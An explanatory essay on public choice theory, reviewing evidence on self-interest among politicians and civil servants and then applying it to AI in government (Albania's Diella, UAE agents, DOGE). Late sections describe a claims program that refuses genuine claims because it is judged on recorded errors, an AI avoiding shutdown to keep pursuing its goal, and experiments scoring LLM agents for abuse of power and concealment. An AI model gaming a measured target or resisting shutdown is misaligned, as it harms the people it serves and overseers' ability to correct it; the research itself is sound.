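If fear of voters had been restraining members, the increase should have been larger, because a Democrat with a safer seat could move further left and her Republican challenger would have to follow her part of the way. The actual increase was about 21 points. Lee and colleagues concluded that voters choose between policies but hardly affect what candidates offer. But party leaders or primary voters might be constraining members, so the result doesn't prove that members vote sincerely either.

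Ebonya Washington (2008) found that each additional daughter made a member of Congress more likely to vote in a liberal direction on women's issues, above all on reproductive rights. She compared members who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters, because politicians do not choose a child's sex to win votes. This influence is separate from re-election and money, though a defender of *Homo economicus* could say that a father who protects his daughter's interests is also protecting his own. Washington's data covered 1997 to 2004, and in 2019 Mia Costa and colleagues found little sign of the effect in later Congresses.

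### Who goes into politics

Brennan and Buchanan feared that political office attracts people who want power for themselves. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan, Olle Folke, Torsten Persson and Johanna Rickne (2017) studied who enters politics in Sweden. They had unusually good data because the country used to test nearly all young men for military service, including their cognitive ability and an interview about leadership. Politicians scored higher than the population they represented and higher than their own brothers, so a privileged upbringing can't fully explain the difference. Even so, the politicians came from a wide range of family backgrounds.

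This shows that a democracy can recruit able people without recruiting only from the elite. It is weak evidence about politicians' motives, since able people may be greedy, and Sweden is one of the least corrupt countries in the world. Most Swedish local politicians also keep their ordinary jobs, so people who want to get rich have little reason to run for office.

Katharina Janezic and Aina Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, tested the honesty of 816 Spanish mayors by asking them to toss a coin in private and report the result. Those who reported heads would receive a detailed report of the survey's findings. About 68 per cent reported heads. A fair coin would have given 50 per cent, so roughly 18 in every 100 mayors must have lied, or more than a third of those who got tails.

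The prize was a report, so the lies were small and harmed almost nobody, and a mayor who told one might still refuse a bribe. The study had no comparison group of ordinary Spaniards, but in a 2014 German telephone study, members of the public who could earn 15 euros by lying about a coin toss reported the winning side slightly less than half the time. Spanish mayors from the two largest parties lied more than the others, and mayors who reported heads were more likely to win the next election. Dishonesty may help politicians stay in office, or ambitious politicians may be more eager both to win elections and to read survey reports.

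### Where self-interest dominates

The clearest signs of self-interest come from politicians who control something valuable that outsiders cannot easily watch, such as Indian ministers, congressional leaders and Brazilian mayors with no further election to fight. Wei and Zhou's comparison is especially useful because it follows the same people before and after promotion, which gave them new opportunities but presumably didn't change their characters. That fits Buchanan's view that conditions matter more than differences between people, although it doesn't show that everyone would use the same opportunity. The evidence from British estates also shows that an organisation can restrain politicians for its own benefit, as the unions did by keeping Labour MPs off company boards.

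Politicians' convictions show most clearly in recorded votes, where a member usually has no money at stake and risks losing only a few supporters by voting on principle. The studies of Congress therefore do not show how many members would keep to their principles if offered a fortune to abandon them. The director of works faces that kind of choice over the bridge, and researchers rarely get to observe a politician in her position unless the politician gives in and an auditor finds out.

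If only a few posts offer opportunities for profit, rules can focus on those posts. Wei and Zhou suggest either banning members of Congress from owning individual shares or restricting leaders' trading much more tightly, with independent monitoring. An honest leader could keep her savings in a fund that tracks the whole market and, judging by how members' own investments perform, would probably be no worse off.

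## Evidence on civil servants

Voters can dismiss a mayor but not the civil servants who work for her. If elections restrain officials, people in permanent jobs should be freer to serve themselves. The best-known prediction of how they would do so comes from William Niskanen's model, in which bureaus try to maximise their budgets.

### Whether officials want larger budgets

*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects work by researchers who tested this prediction. It reasonably supports the claim that bureaus ask for more money each year. These requests are weak evidence of officials' motives, because a bureau with more pensioners to pay must ask for more whoever runs it, and a bureau that expects cuts has good reason to pad its request.

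The claim that officials profit when their agency's budget grows has much less support. In 1989 Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found that working in a fast-growing agency raised an American federal employee's salary very little. Civil service pay depends mostly on grade and seniority, so an ambitious official can usually gain more by moving to a better job than by enlarging her bureau.

Some economists inferred budget maximisation from the overall growth of government. Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites a 1977 estimate by Thomas Borcherding that rising public demand explains only about half of that growth. Borcherding's figures on income, wealth and population did not explain the other half, which could come from lobbying or vote trading as easily as from ambitious officials.

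Julie Dolan asked officials directly. In 1996 and 1997 she surveyed members of the Senior Executive Service, the top career grade of the US federal government, about 15 areas of spending, and compared their answers with the public's. Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, reported that 47 per cent of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, but fewer than 10 per cent of the executives did. The executives were keener than the public on spending in only two areas, the environment and foreign aid. (The executives may simply have had a better idea of how little foreign aid costs.)

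Officials could want a small government overall but a large budget for their own department, and Dolan also checked for this. Executives at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all handled by their own department, and they thought public schools deserved an increase more than these programs did. Dolan (2002), in *The Budget‐Minimizing Bureaucrat*, took this as evidence against the theory, though she acknowledged that people who answer polls rarely think about the total cost. Officials can also sound more frugal in a survey than they are. Cynthia Bowling, Chung-Lae Cho and Deil Wright (2004) later used surveys of American state agency heads going back to 1964 and found that many wanted no expansion of their own agencies, while others wanted a great deal.

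How officials spend money they already have may be more telling. Most American federal agencies lose any money they have not committed by the end of the financial year. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017) found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week, and that computer projects bought in that last week received lower quality ratings. Officials therefore seem to prefer spending money on something of little value to returning it. However, an agency head who sincerely wants to serve the public but fears a smaller budget next year would do the same.

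Officials can also increase budgets for reasons other than personal financial gain. Chile's budget office limits both how many people a public body may employ and how much it may spend on them. Cornejo Rallo (2021), in *Controlando al “burócrata maximizador del presupuesto”*, thinks these controls rest on Niskanen's assumption that bureaucrats maximize their budgets. Heads of these bodies can still raise the payroll by moving contract staff to higher grades. They may do so because staff associations press them, because good people would otherwise leave, or because they think it fair.

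### Diplomats who could not be fined

Surveys about budgets are weak evidence of how officials behave when they could break a rule for their own benefit. Comparing countries doesn't separate the effect of tolerance for corruption from that of weak punishment, because places where people tolerate corruption also tend to punish it less. Separating them requires studying officials from many countries who all face the same punishment, or none.

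Diplomats at the United Nations in New York have legal immunity, so until late 2002 the city could ticket their cars but could not make them pay. In about five years they accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid parking tickets. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries who did similar work, mostly within a mile of each other. Since none of them faced a penalty, differences in their unpaid tickets should mainly reflect the norms they brought from home.

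Around October 2002 the city began removing the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The diplomats' home countries had not changed, so a sudden change in behaviour should be due to enforcement. The table shows unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for six countries. The corruption index draws mostly on surveys of experts and investors. The average country scores zero, and a higher score means more corruption.

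| | Corruption index | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Norms affected how diplomats behaved. After allowing for the size of each mission, Fisman and Miguel estimated that a country with Norway's score on the corruption index would have about 80 per cent fewer parking violations than one with Nigeria's. The pattern held for tickets issued late at night and far from the UN, so it does not merely reflect busy people parking near work. But there were large exceptions, such as Kuwait and Colombia, and the raw correlation between the index and violations per diplomat was only about 0.18, so a country's reputation is a poor guide to how its officials will behave in a particular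 job.

Enforcement had an even larger effect, reducing unpaid tickets by about 98 per cent, with similar proportional falls for diplomats from more and less corrupt countries. The total of paid and unpaid tickets also fell by more than 90 per cent, so the drop did not come only from diplomats paying their fines.

Pure self-interest explains diplomats' parking in New York poorly before 2002, when the lack of enforcement should have led them to park wherever they liked, and very well afterwards. Before enforcement, diplomats from about twenty countries had average numbers of unpaid violations that round to zero, although a few of those missions had broken the rules and paid their fines. Some diplomats may have feared punishment at home, but Fisman and Miguel found only 25 stories on the subject in a search of 504 European news outlets, most of them about the general problem, and early offenders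 did not leave New York any sooner than their colleagues.

The study also bears on Bruno Frey's worry that controls destroy goodwill. None of the countries with a clean record before the crackdown averaged one unpaid ticket per diplomat per year after it. If anything, the lack of enforcement seems to have eroded goodwill. Violations increased the longer diplomats stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was largest among those from less corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level.

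### Audits of village roads

Enforcement worked so well partly because an illegally parked car is easy to see, but theft from a building project is easier to hide. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before work began that government auditors would definitely inspect the project. In the others, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. Because the choice was random, villages with strict and lax norms were equally likely to be in either group, so a difference between the groups should come from the audits.

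Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They also asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with the cost the village had reported. Some material is always lost during construction, so he had four short roads built under supervision to measure how much even honest builders lose.

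The share of spending that was missing was 27.7 per cent in villages with the usual risk of an audit and 19.2 per cent in villages where an audit was certain. The share fell throughout the range, from villages with little missing to villages with a lot, which suggests that the audits did more than stop a few large thefts. The reduction was just as large in villages that the auditors visited only after construction, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough.

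Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly bad paperwork, which rarely proves theft, and prosecutors seldom charged village officials. The main penalty was embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken's estimates imply that only about 6 per cent of the money went missing there. Villagers had also elected the teams that ran the projects, so their members were somewhere between politicians and civil servants.

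The audits also led project officials to give more of the jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. Olken thinks the officials may have replaced one form of corruption with another, although relatives may also have been more reliable workers.

Buchanan's critics asked who would guard the guardians, a question that also applies to the auditors here. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in such experiments, notes that many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt, but the agency's audits still reduced theft.

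Olken also tried letting villagers do the monitoring. He sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for their spending, which raised attendance by about 40 per cent. This reduced missing wages but had little effect on the total amount missing. Mancur Olson would have predicted this difference, because an unpaid worker gains directly from complaining, whereas a villager who checks the gravel does the work alone for a benefit shared by the whole village.

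Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that inviting villagers did substantially reduce missing spending where no audit was planned, but had no effect where auditors were coming. A new inspector can therefore displace people who would otherwise have kept watch, so a city that counts only what the inspector catches will overestimate the benefit.

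Controls can also get in the way of ordinary work. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat (2021) ran an experiment with 600 officials who bought supplies for the government of Punjab, in Pakistan. Giving these officials more freedom from the auditors who approved their purchases reduced the prices they paid by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where auditors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect on average. Punjab's controls cost more than they saved, whereas the Indonesian audits seem to have hindered honest builders very little.

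### Who wants a government job

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested whether dishonest people are more likely to want government work. In Bangalore, India, 669 final-year students each rolled a die 42 times and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34 per cent reported totals that an honest player would exceed only once in a hundred attempts.

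Students who cheated were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job. Less generous students were also more likely to want one. To check whether the game predicted dishonesty at work, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance other researchers had monitored with random visits. Nurses who reported above-average totals were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent.

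Students who cheated were more likely to want government jobs, but only slightly. Suppose half of all students cheat, and 60 per cent of the honest ones want government jobs. If cheats are 6.3 per cent more likely to want them, about 64 per cent do, and cheats make up roughly 52 per cent of the applicants instead of 50. Applicants' preferences alone could hardly explain a very corrupt civil service, and not everyone who wants a government job gets one. The nurses cheated much less than the students, with only 9 per cent reporting implausibly high totals, though they differed from the students in many other ways.

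Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite in Denmark, which usually ranks as the least corrupt country in the world. They invited students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to guess the results of dice rolls for money. The students saw each roll before reporting what they had guessed, so they could cheat without being caught. Around one in six barely cheated, and about one in five cheated almost every time. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

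Pay explains part of the difference. Danish students who cared a lot about pay cheated more and preferred the private sector, which pays better. Students who gave more away in another game cheated less and preferred public service. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between public and private jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more dishonest students to public jobs.

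The American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) suggests that Denmark's relatively low public salaries may be part of the reason its government attracts honest people. This casts doubt on the common advice to pay officials well so that they have more to lose from taking bribes. However, the students in the study were answering questions about hypothetical salaries.

Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) studied a Mexican programme that was hiring development workers for poor areas. The programme randomly assigned recruitment sites to offer either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted more capable applicants, who were no less inclined towards public service than those who applied at the lower salary.

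In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues varied how the government advertised for rural health workers. Some posters stressed career prospects and others serving the community. The career posters attracted some less generous people, but these were mainly weaker applicants, whom the selection panels turned down. The workers hired through those posters were more talented and equally generous, and the areas they served had about 25 per cent less child malnutrition. Everyone did the same job once hired, so the difference came from who had applied.

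Erika Deserranno found a less encouraging result in Uganda, where a charity was recruiting people to promote health in their villages. Advertising higher expected earnings discouraged more generous people from applying. The experiments suggest that better pay doesn't always drive away public-spirited people, especially if recruiters choose carefully among the applicants. None of them measured cheating, so they don't contradict the Danish result, and a higher salary might attract people who are both more able and less honest.

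### Officials who disagree with the president

Civil servants may also care about what the government is trying to do. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched the personnel records of US federal officials from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees turned over when the presidency changed parties, but career officials did not, so at any time many career officials were working for a president from the opposing party.

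The three economists then looked at officials who manage government contracts. Contracts ran further over budget and finished later when the official and the president were from different parties. The economists compared each official's contracts under a president of her own party with those under a president of the other party, so lasting differences between officials in ability or honesty can't explain the result.

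The officials' pay and duties did not depend on who was president, so a purely selfish official should have worked equally hard under either president, as should one who cared only about the taxpayer. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu think morale falls when people no longer believe in their organisation's mission. If that is right, the officials were not selfish in the usual sense, but their disappointment still harmed the public. Replacing them all after every election might raise morale, but the government would lose their experience, and a president could use the jobs as rewards.

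Conviction and money can both affect the same official. The Midwest Political Science Association's *Controlling agency choke points* reports that senior career officials are more likely to leave work on major American regulations after the White House changes party and when salaries outside government rise.

### Why countries differ

The Indian and Danish results could have arisen even if Indians and Danes want the same things. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, a conference summary of the Danish study, Olsen argues that differences between countries persist partly because of whether honest or dishonest people select into public service. Suppose, for example, that a private job is worth 100 to everyone and a government job pays 90. In an honest civil service, a public-spirited person gets satisfaction worth another 15, and a dishonest person can gain 5 by cheating on expenses. In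 a corrupt service, the public-spirited person's satisfaction is worth only 5, because her colleagues undo much of her work, while the dishonest person can collect bribes worth 30.

| | Private job | Government job, honest service | Government job, corrupt service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public-spirited person** | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| **Dishonest person** | 100 | 95 | 120 |

An honest civil service attracts public-spirited people and a corrupt one attracts dishonest people, so each stays as it is. Two countries can therefore have very different civil services even if their populations are equally selfish.

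The historian Mette Frisk Jensen told ScienceNordic that Denmark's low corruption owes much to the absolute monarchy that began in 1660. Its kings wanted to secure wealth and power for their successors, so they demanded complete loyalty from their officials and forbade corruption. On this account, honest administration began with the self-interest of rulers. But plenty of absolute monarchs elsewhere made similar demands and did not get honest officials, so the explanation is incomplete.

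Enforcement can probably change behaviour faster than recruitment can. In New York, it almost eliminated violations within months, without replacing the diplomats or waiting for their countries' norms to change. Recruitment matters more where nobody can easily see what officials do, and the right pay policy there may depend on how honest the service already is. In the example, raising government pay by 6 would bring the dishonest person into the honest service, as the Danish students' answers suggest. The same increase would bring the public-spirited person into the corrupt service, where the dishonest person would have applied anyway.

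## Whose interests an AI-run government would serve

Audits, salaries and careful recruitment are ways to influence how human officials behave. Some governments have begun to give official work to AI systems, which nobody pays or promotes. In an AI-run government, such systems would make or carry out a large share of official decisions. No country has such a government yet, but a few have announced plans that would move them closer to one.

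### What governments have delegated so far

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister and a role in public procurement to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping citizens use the state's online services. A year later that role was still unclear. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of the Public Procurement Agency called the project "still in development" and said its technical specifications were barely finished. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. According to *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promised that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, probably 2027, according to a government notice, MIA's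 *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that its managers rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* reports that the case involves 19 tenders worth about €59 million, and that the agency's former director and her deputy deny the charges. So far there is no sign that anyone used Diella itself to rig a tender.

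In April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan, in which AI agents, programs that pursue goals with limited supervision, would deliver half of government services within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". In November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform for the agents. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the first partners. How much the plan delegates to AI depends on which services count toward the half. An executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* thought the target was achievable if it includes services in which AI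 merely assists, but thought that trust and accountability were holding back full autonomy in complex areas.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, though this count doesn't show how many decisions those uses affect. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up to cut federal spending and staff, used an AI model to sort employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that DOGE later used AI to judge whether employees' work was critical, based on their own descriptions of it.

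### A minister without cousins

Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție* retells an interview in which Rama described Albania as a country of cousins, where it is hard to keep dealings completely fair. Diella has no relatives to favor, and Rama has also said that it never sleeps, doesn't need to be paid and "has no personal interests" (quoted in MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*).

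This argument doesn't require software to be wise or well-meaning. It requires only that software lack the motives that make officials dangerous in the public choice models. A program that scores bids has no use for votes, a larger budget or a retirement job. Software can also remove small bribes, because a clerk who can delay a permit can charge for not delaying it. Antena 3 reports that Diella's online service has done away with an old practice of bribing officials for faster documents and appointments. (That may be the most convincing part of the Albanian case, but an ordinary website could do the same.)

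Software is also easier to test for favoritism than an official is. An auditor can run a program on 500 old tenders, swap the firms' names and see whether any awards change, which would show that the names influenced the result. The same test wouldn't work on the director of works, who would remember last year's bidders.

In *Cyberdelegation and the Administrative State* (2016), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, wrote that computer programs might have advantages over human decision-makers in some agency work. But he added that relying on them would raise hard questions about which goals to build into them and how much people should still deliberate.

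The main objection begins with the choice of goals. If the city replaces its director with a program, the $12 million bid still contains $2 million of extra profit, and the firm can spend some of it on whoever writes the program's instructions. Suppose the lowest bid gets 100 points for price and other bids get proportionately fewer, so the more expensive firm gets about 83. An official then adds a score for "experience with river bridges", on which the cheaper firm gets 50 and the more expensive one 100, although both would do equally good work.

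| Weight on experience | Cheaper firm | More expensive firm | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 90 | 87 | Cheaper |
| 30 per cent | 85 | 88 | More expensive |

The award switches to a different firm once experience counts for more than 25 per cent. The program follows its instructions whether the weight is above or below that level, so an auditor who swaps the firms' names will find nothing wrong. Because the same weight applies to every bridge contract, the official who sets it has more to sell than a director who awards one contract at a time. But the weight is a single number that is or could be published, and every losing firm has a reason to question it.

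Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, has a similar concern about Diella. He worries that its makers could have set it up from the start to let doubtful contracts through or give the government unreliable data, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026). Albania's experience shows why the people who run such a system need as much scrutiny as the officials it replaces, but not yet whether software reduces corruption. The charges against AKSHI's managers remain unproven, and Diella has no known record of awarding contracts.

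People also decide what to do with a program's results. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose software identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

Two parts of public choice, the response to rewards and the fear of removal, therefore don't apply to the program itself. Some familiar protections, such as a waiting period before taking a job with a contractor, also become pointless because such a job can't tempt a program. But the people around it still have hidden information and differing aims. Bidders know their costs better than the city does, and the official who chose the weights knows why she chose them.

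### When officials cannot refuse

Hume noted in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his soldiers by persuasion. Even a despot needs people to carry out his orders, and they have interests and opinions of their own. The more troubling argument about AI in government is that a leader might no longer need people to carry out his orders.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the US Department of Justice, thinks the real limit on presidential power has always been practical. A president can't supervise nearly three million employees, who can delay an order, misread it or quietly resist. President Truman predicted that his successor, Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and that "nothing will happen".

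AI could change this in stages. Software can already read officials' messages for signs of dissent, and the DOGE emails were a small step towards this. A government could then train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and run every memo and recommendation through it. The model could supply a presidential view on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or the labelling of organic food. Rozenshtein calls the result the unitary artificial executive, after the theory that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president alone. He believes today's technology is sufficient and current legal doctrine would allow it. This is a forecast, and running an agency requires far more than sorting replies to a mass email.

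In February 2025, while DOGE was cutting staff, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly worried that replacing civil servants with AI would give more control to the few people who direct the systems.

Replacing officials with software could make unlawful orders easier to carry out. Suppose such an order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all 20 comply and keep quiet is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If software does most of the work and only two officials are needed, the chance rises to 81 per cent. These figures assume that officials decide independently and that the leader can't replace those who refuse. In practice the leader would try to pick loyal people, so the 20 officials would protect the public less than the figures suggest.

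Public choice economists have usually treated officials' freedom from control as the problem. Niskanen, for example, wanted to strengthen the legislature against bureaus that hid their costs. But Rozenshtein suggests that "bureaucratic slack", professional independence and expert dissent may help to prevent tyranny. They can both be right, because whether tighter control over officials helps the public depends on whether the person in control wants roughly what the public wants.

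Control over enforcement raises the same problem. Legislators often set harsh penalties assuming that officials will pursue only the serious cases. If one offender in ten is fined $1,000, the average offender pays $100. Software that detects every offence raises that average to $1,000 without a vote in the legislature. A government with such software can also choose to punish every offence its opponents commit.

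The main objection is that officials who refuse are not always protecting the public. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu linked political disagreement to contract overruns, which did the public no good. An official who blocks a lawful reform because she dislikes it is overruling the voters. Officials also comply when they should not. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments, calculating debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this method had no legal basis, but the scheme ran until 2019 and wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion.

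The value of officials' power to refuse orders therefore depends on how they use it. Suppose one order in 100 is an abuse that would cost the public $500 million, and officials stop such orders half the time. They also delay the other 99, at a cost of $1 million each. For every 100 orders, their power to refuse then saves $250 million on average and costs $99 million. If the abuse would cost only $100 million, the average saving falls to $50 million and the public would be better off with obedient software. The case for keeping officials who can refuse is strongest where a single abuse could be disastrous, as in policing, the army and the running of elections.

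AI may strengthen a government's opponents as well as the government itself. Bullock and colleagues consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at all decision-making tasks. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could help create a "despotic Leviathan" through surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan" if companies and other groups gain so much from AGI that the state can no longer govern them. Rozenshtein's lecture deals mainly with the danger of a despotic state. A country that kept its officials slow and independent while private groups automated would be more exposed to the danger of an absent one.

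Nearly all of public choice still applies in this account, because people still direct the system. They can hide their instructions to it, they want things that the public may not want, and they respond to rewards. It is less certain that they fear removal, because a leader who needs fewer officials has fewer people who can desert him. Rozenshtein adds that an executive could use AI to flood voters with personalised messages just when they might want to remove him.

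### Sellers and their regulators

Officials who buy AI also respond to rewards. Sheikh Mohammed said that the UAE would measure performance across government by "speed of adoption", as well as by the quality of implementation and mastery of AI. Speed is probably the easiest of the three to measure, so a public choice economist would expect department heads to automate whatever they can report as adopted soonest, and to call a service AI-driven when the software does little more than fill in a form. The economist would expect this even of officials who aren't greedy, as long as they are ambitious and have a deadline.

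Firms that sell AI systems to the government resemble the suppliers in Niskanen's theory, who gain when a bureau grows and campaign for its budget. They may also become hard to replace. If moving its work to another supplier would cost a ministry $50 million, its current supplier can add nearly that much to its price before the ministry would save money by leaving. A shared platform might weaken this power by letting ministries switch between suppliers, or strengthen it if the platform depends on one supplier.

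Dean Ball, an American policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, has used public choice to argue that an AI regulator would be captured, meaning that it would come to serve an organised interest instead of the public. Olson's reasoning about small groups explains how this could happen. Three large developers might each gain billions from a licensing rule that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. They would study every draft, hire the regulator's former staff and supply most of its technical advice, while the public paid slightly more for software and never heard of the rule. Professions that feared competition from AI would also have a reason to lobby.

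The risk of capture is a good reason not to assume that a regulator will be benevolent. It is a weaker reason for having no regulator, because the same firms would then lobby the ministries that buy from them. Comparing a real regulator with ministries that are assumed to buy well without inspection would repeat the mistake that Buchanan found in other economists. Capture is also a matter of degree, and it should be harder where the regulator's findings are public and rival firms can challenge them.

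### An agent with no career

An AI system may fail to do what the public wants even if nobody involved is corrupt. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield made this argument in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), which treats the designer of an AI system as a principal and the system as an agent. No contract can cover every situation. A human employee fills the gaps with help from law, custom and a sense of what the employer would obviously object to, but an AI system may have none of these unless somebody finds a way to build them in.

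Suppose a welfare office is choosing between two programs for deciding claims and wants the one that makes fewer errors. It handles 1,000 claims, of which 900 are genuine and 100 fraudulent. Later checks reveal every fraudulent claim that a program paid. But the office learns of a wrongly refused claim only if the claimant appeals, and just one in ten does.

| | Cautious program | Strict program |
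|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims paid | 40 | 10 |
| Genuine claims refused | 10 | 100 |
| **True errors** | **50** | **110** |
| **Errors the office records** | **41** | **20** |

The office will choose the strict program, even though that program makes more than twice as many errors. If the office instead trains a program to reduce recorded errors, it will tend to get something like the strict one without choosing it. This is still recognisably a principal-agent problem, although the program gains nothing from refusing claims and the people who wrote the target may have been entirely honest.

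Many human officials have been given the same bad target, but an official might notice that desperate people kept coming back to her desk, and different officials would probably react to the target in different ways. Copies of one program would all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 100 cities has its own director of works, and one director in ten shuts out good builders. About ten cities suffer, and the builders can find work elsewhere. If all 100 cities instead use a program that has a one-in-ten chance of the same fault, they all suffer if the fault occurs and none does otherwise. The expected number of cities affected is ten either way, but builders shut out everywhere may go bankrupt, which would hurt every city for years. If the harm rises with the square of the number of cities affected, the expected harm is about 100 units with separate directors and 0.1 × 100², or 1,000, with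 the shared program. This is Brennan and Buchanan's argument about averages, applied to faults that occur together.

The main objection is that a program has no aims, and that calling it an agent excuses the people who built it. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that Diella is essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name (reported in ABC Color). He wants a named person to be legally responsible for its decisions. He seems right about responsibility, especially for a system as simple as Diella. But the welfare example doesn't depend on the program having aims. The office would lose just as much if everyone called the strict program a badly designed tool, and it would still need a way to discover the refusals.

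Hidden information is a more serious problem here than in Niskanen's model, where the head of the bureau knew the true cost. With a complex AI system, even the supplier may not know why it refused a particular claim. Testing partly makes up for this, since an inspector can give the system thousands of invented claims whose right answers are known.

Rewards also affect programs differently from officials. A director changes her behaviour this year because of a bonus she expects next year. Developers reward a program during training, which shapes how it behaves afterwards, but a city can't usually improve the program's work by promising it a reward. Economists' standard remedy for a wayward agent is to pay for results, and here the city would pay the supplier. If it pays for each error avoided, it must count the errors properly, or it will be paying for the strict program.

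It is disputed whether the threat of removal would influence an AI official. A program has no salary or pension to lose, but one that plans ahead may have a reason to avoid being switched off whatever its goal is, because it can't achieve the goal once it stops running. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents act on such reasons. If they do, fear of removal, the fourth part of public choice, would still apply, though in a form the field's founders did not expect. If they don't, dismissing a program will stop the harm it is doing but won't deter the next program, so only people can be deterred. In Albania, the opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for Diella's decisions, and the case is pending.

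## Experiments with AI agents in government roles

Researchers have begun to test how AI officials would respond to rewards, scrutiny and elections. They build simulated governments and give the offices to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A researcher can put copies of the same model under two different constitutions, which avoids the differences between people that always complicate comparisons of human officials.

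### Three constitutions, six models

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, built governments in which each AI agent plays a whole institution, such as the Treasury or the parliament. Their "communist" template has 21 agents and concentrates power in a General Secretary, a Politburo and a Central Committee. The "socialist" template has 23, including an elected prime minister, a parliament, a constitutional court and a labour council. The "US federal" template has 28 and separates the president and departments from Congress, the courts and an audit office. The labels are only names for scenarios, so the results are not evidence about real countries.

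At each step, agents read about recent events and write what they will do next, and another model acting as game master decides what happens. Afterwards a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges the transcript in short segments. It scores each segment from 0 to 5 for abuse of power (30 per cent of the total), private benefit (25), concealment (25) and harm to institutions (20). A segment with scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2 gets

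0.30 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 = 3.1

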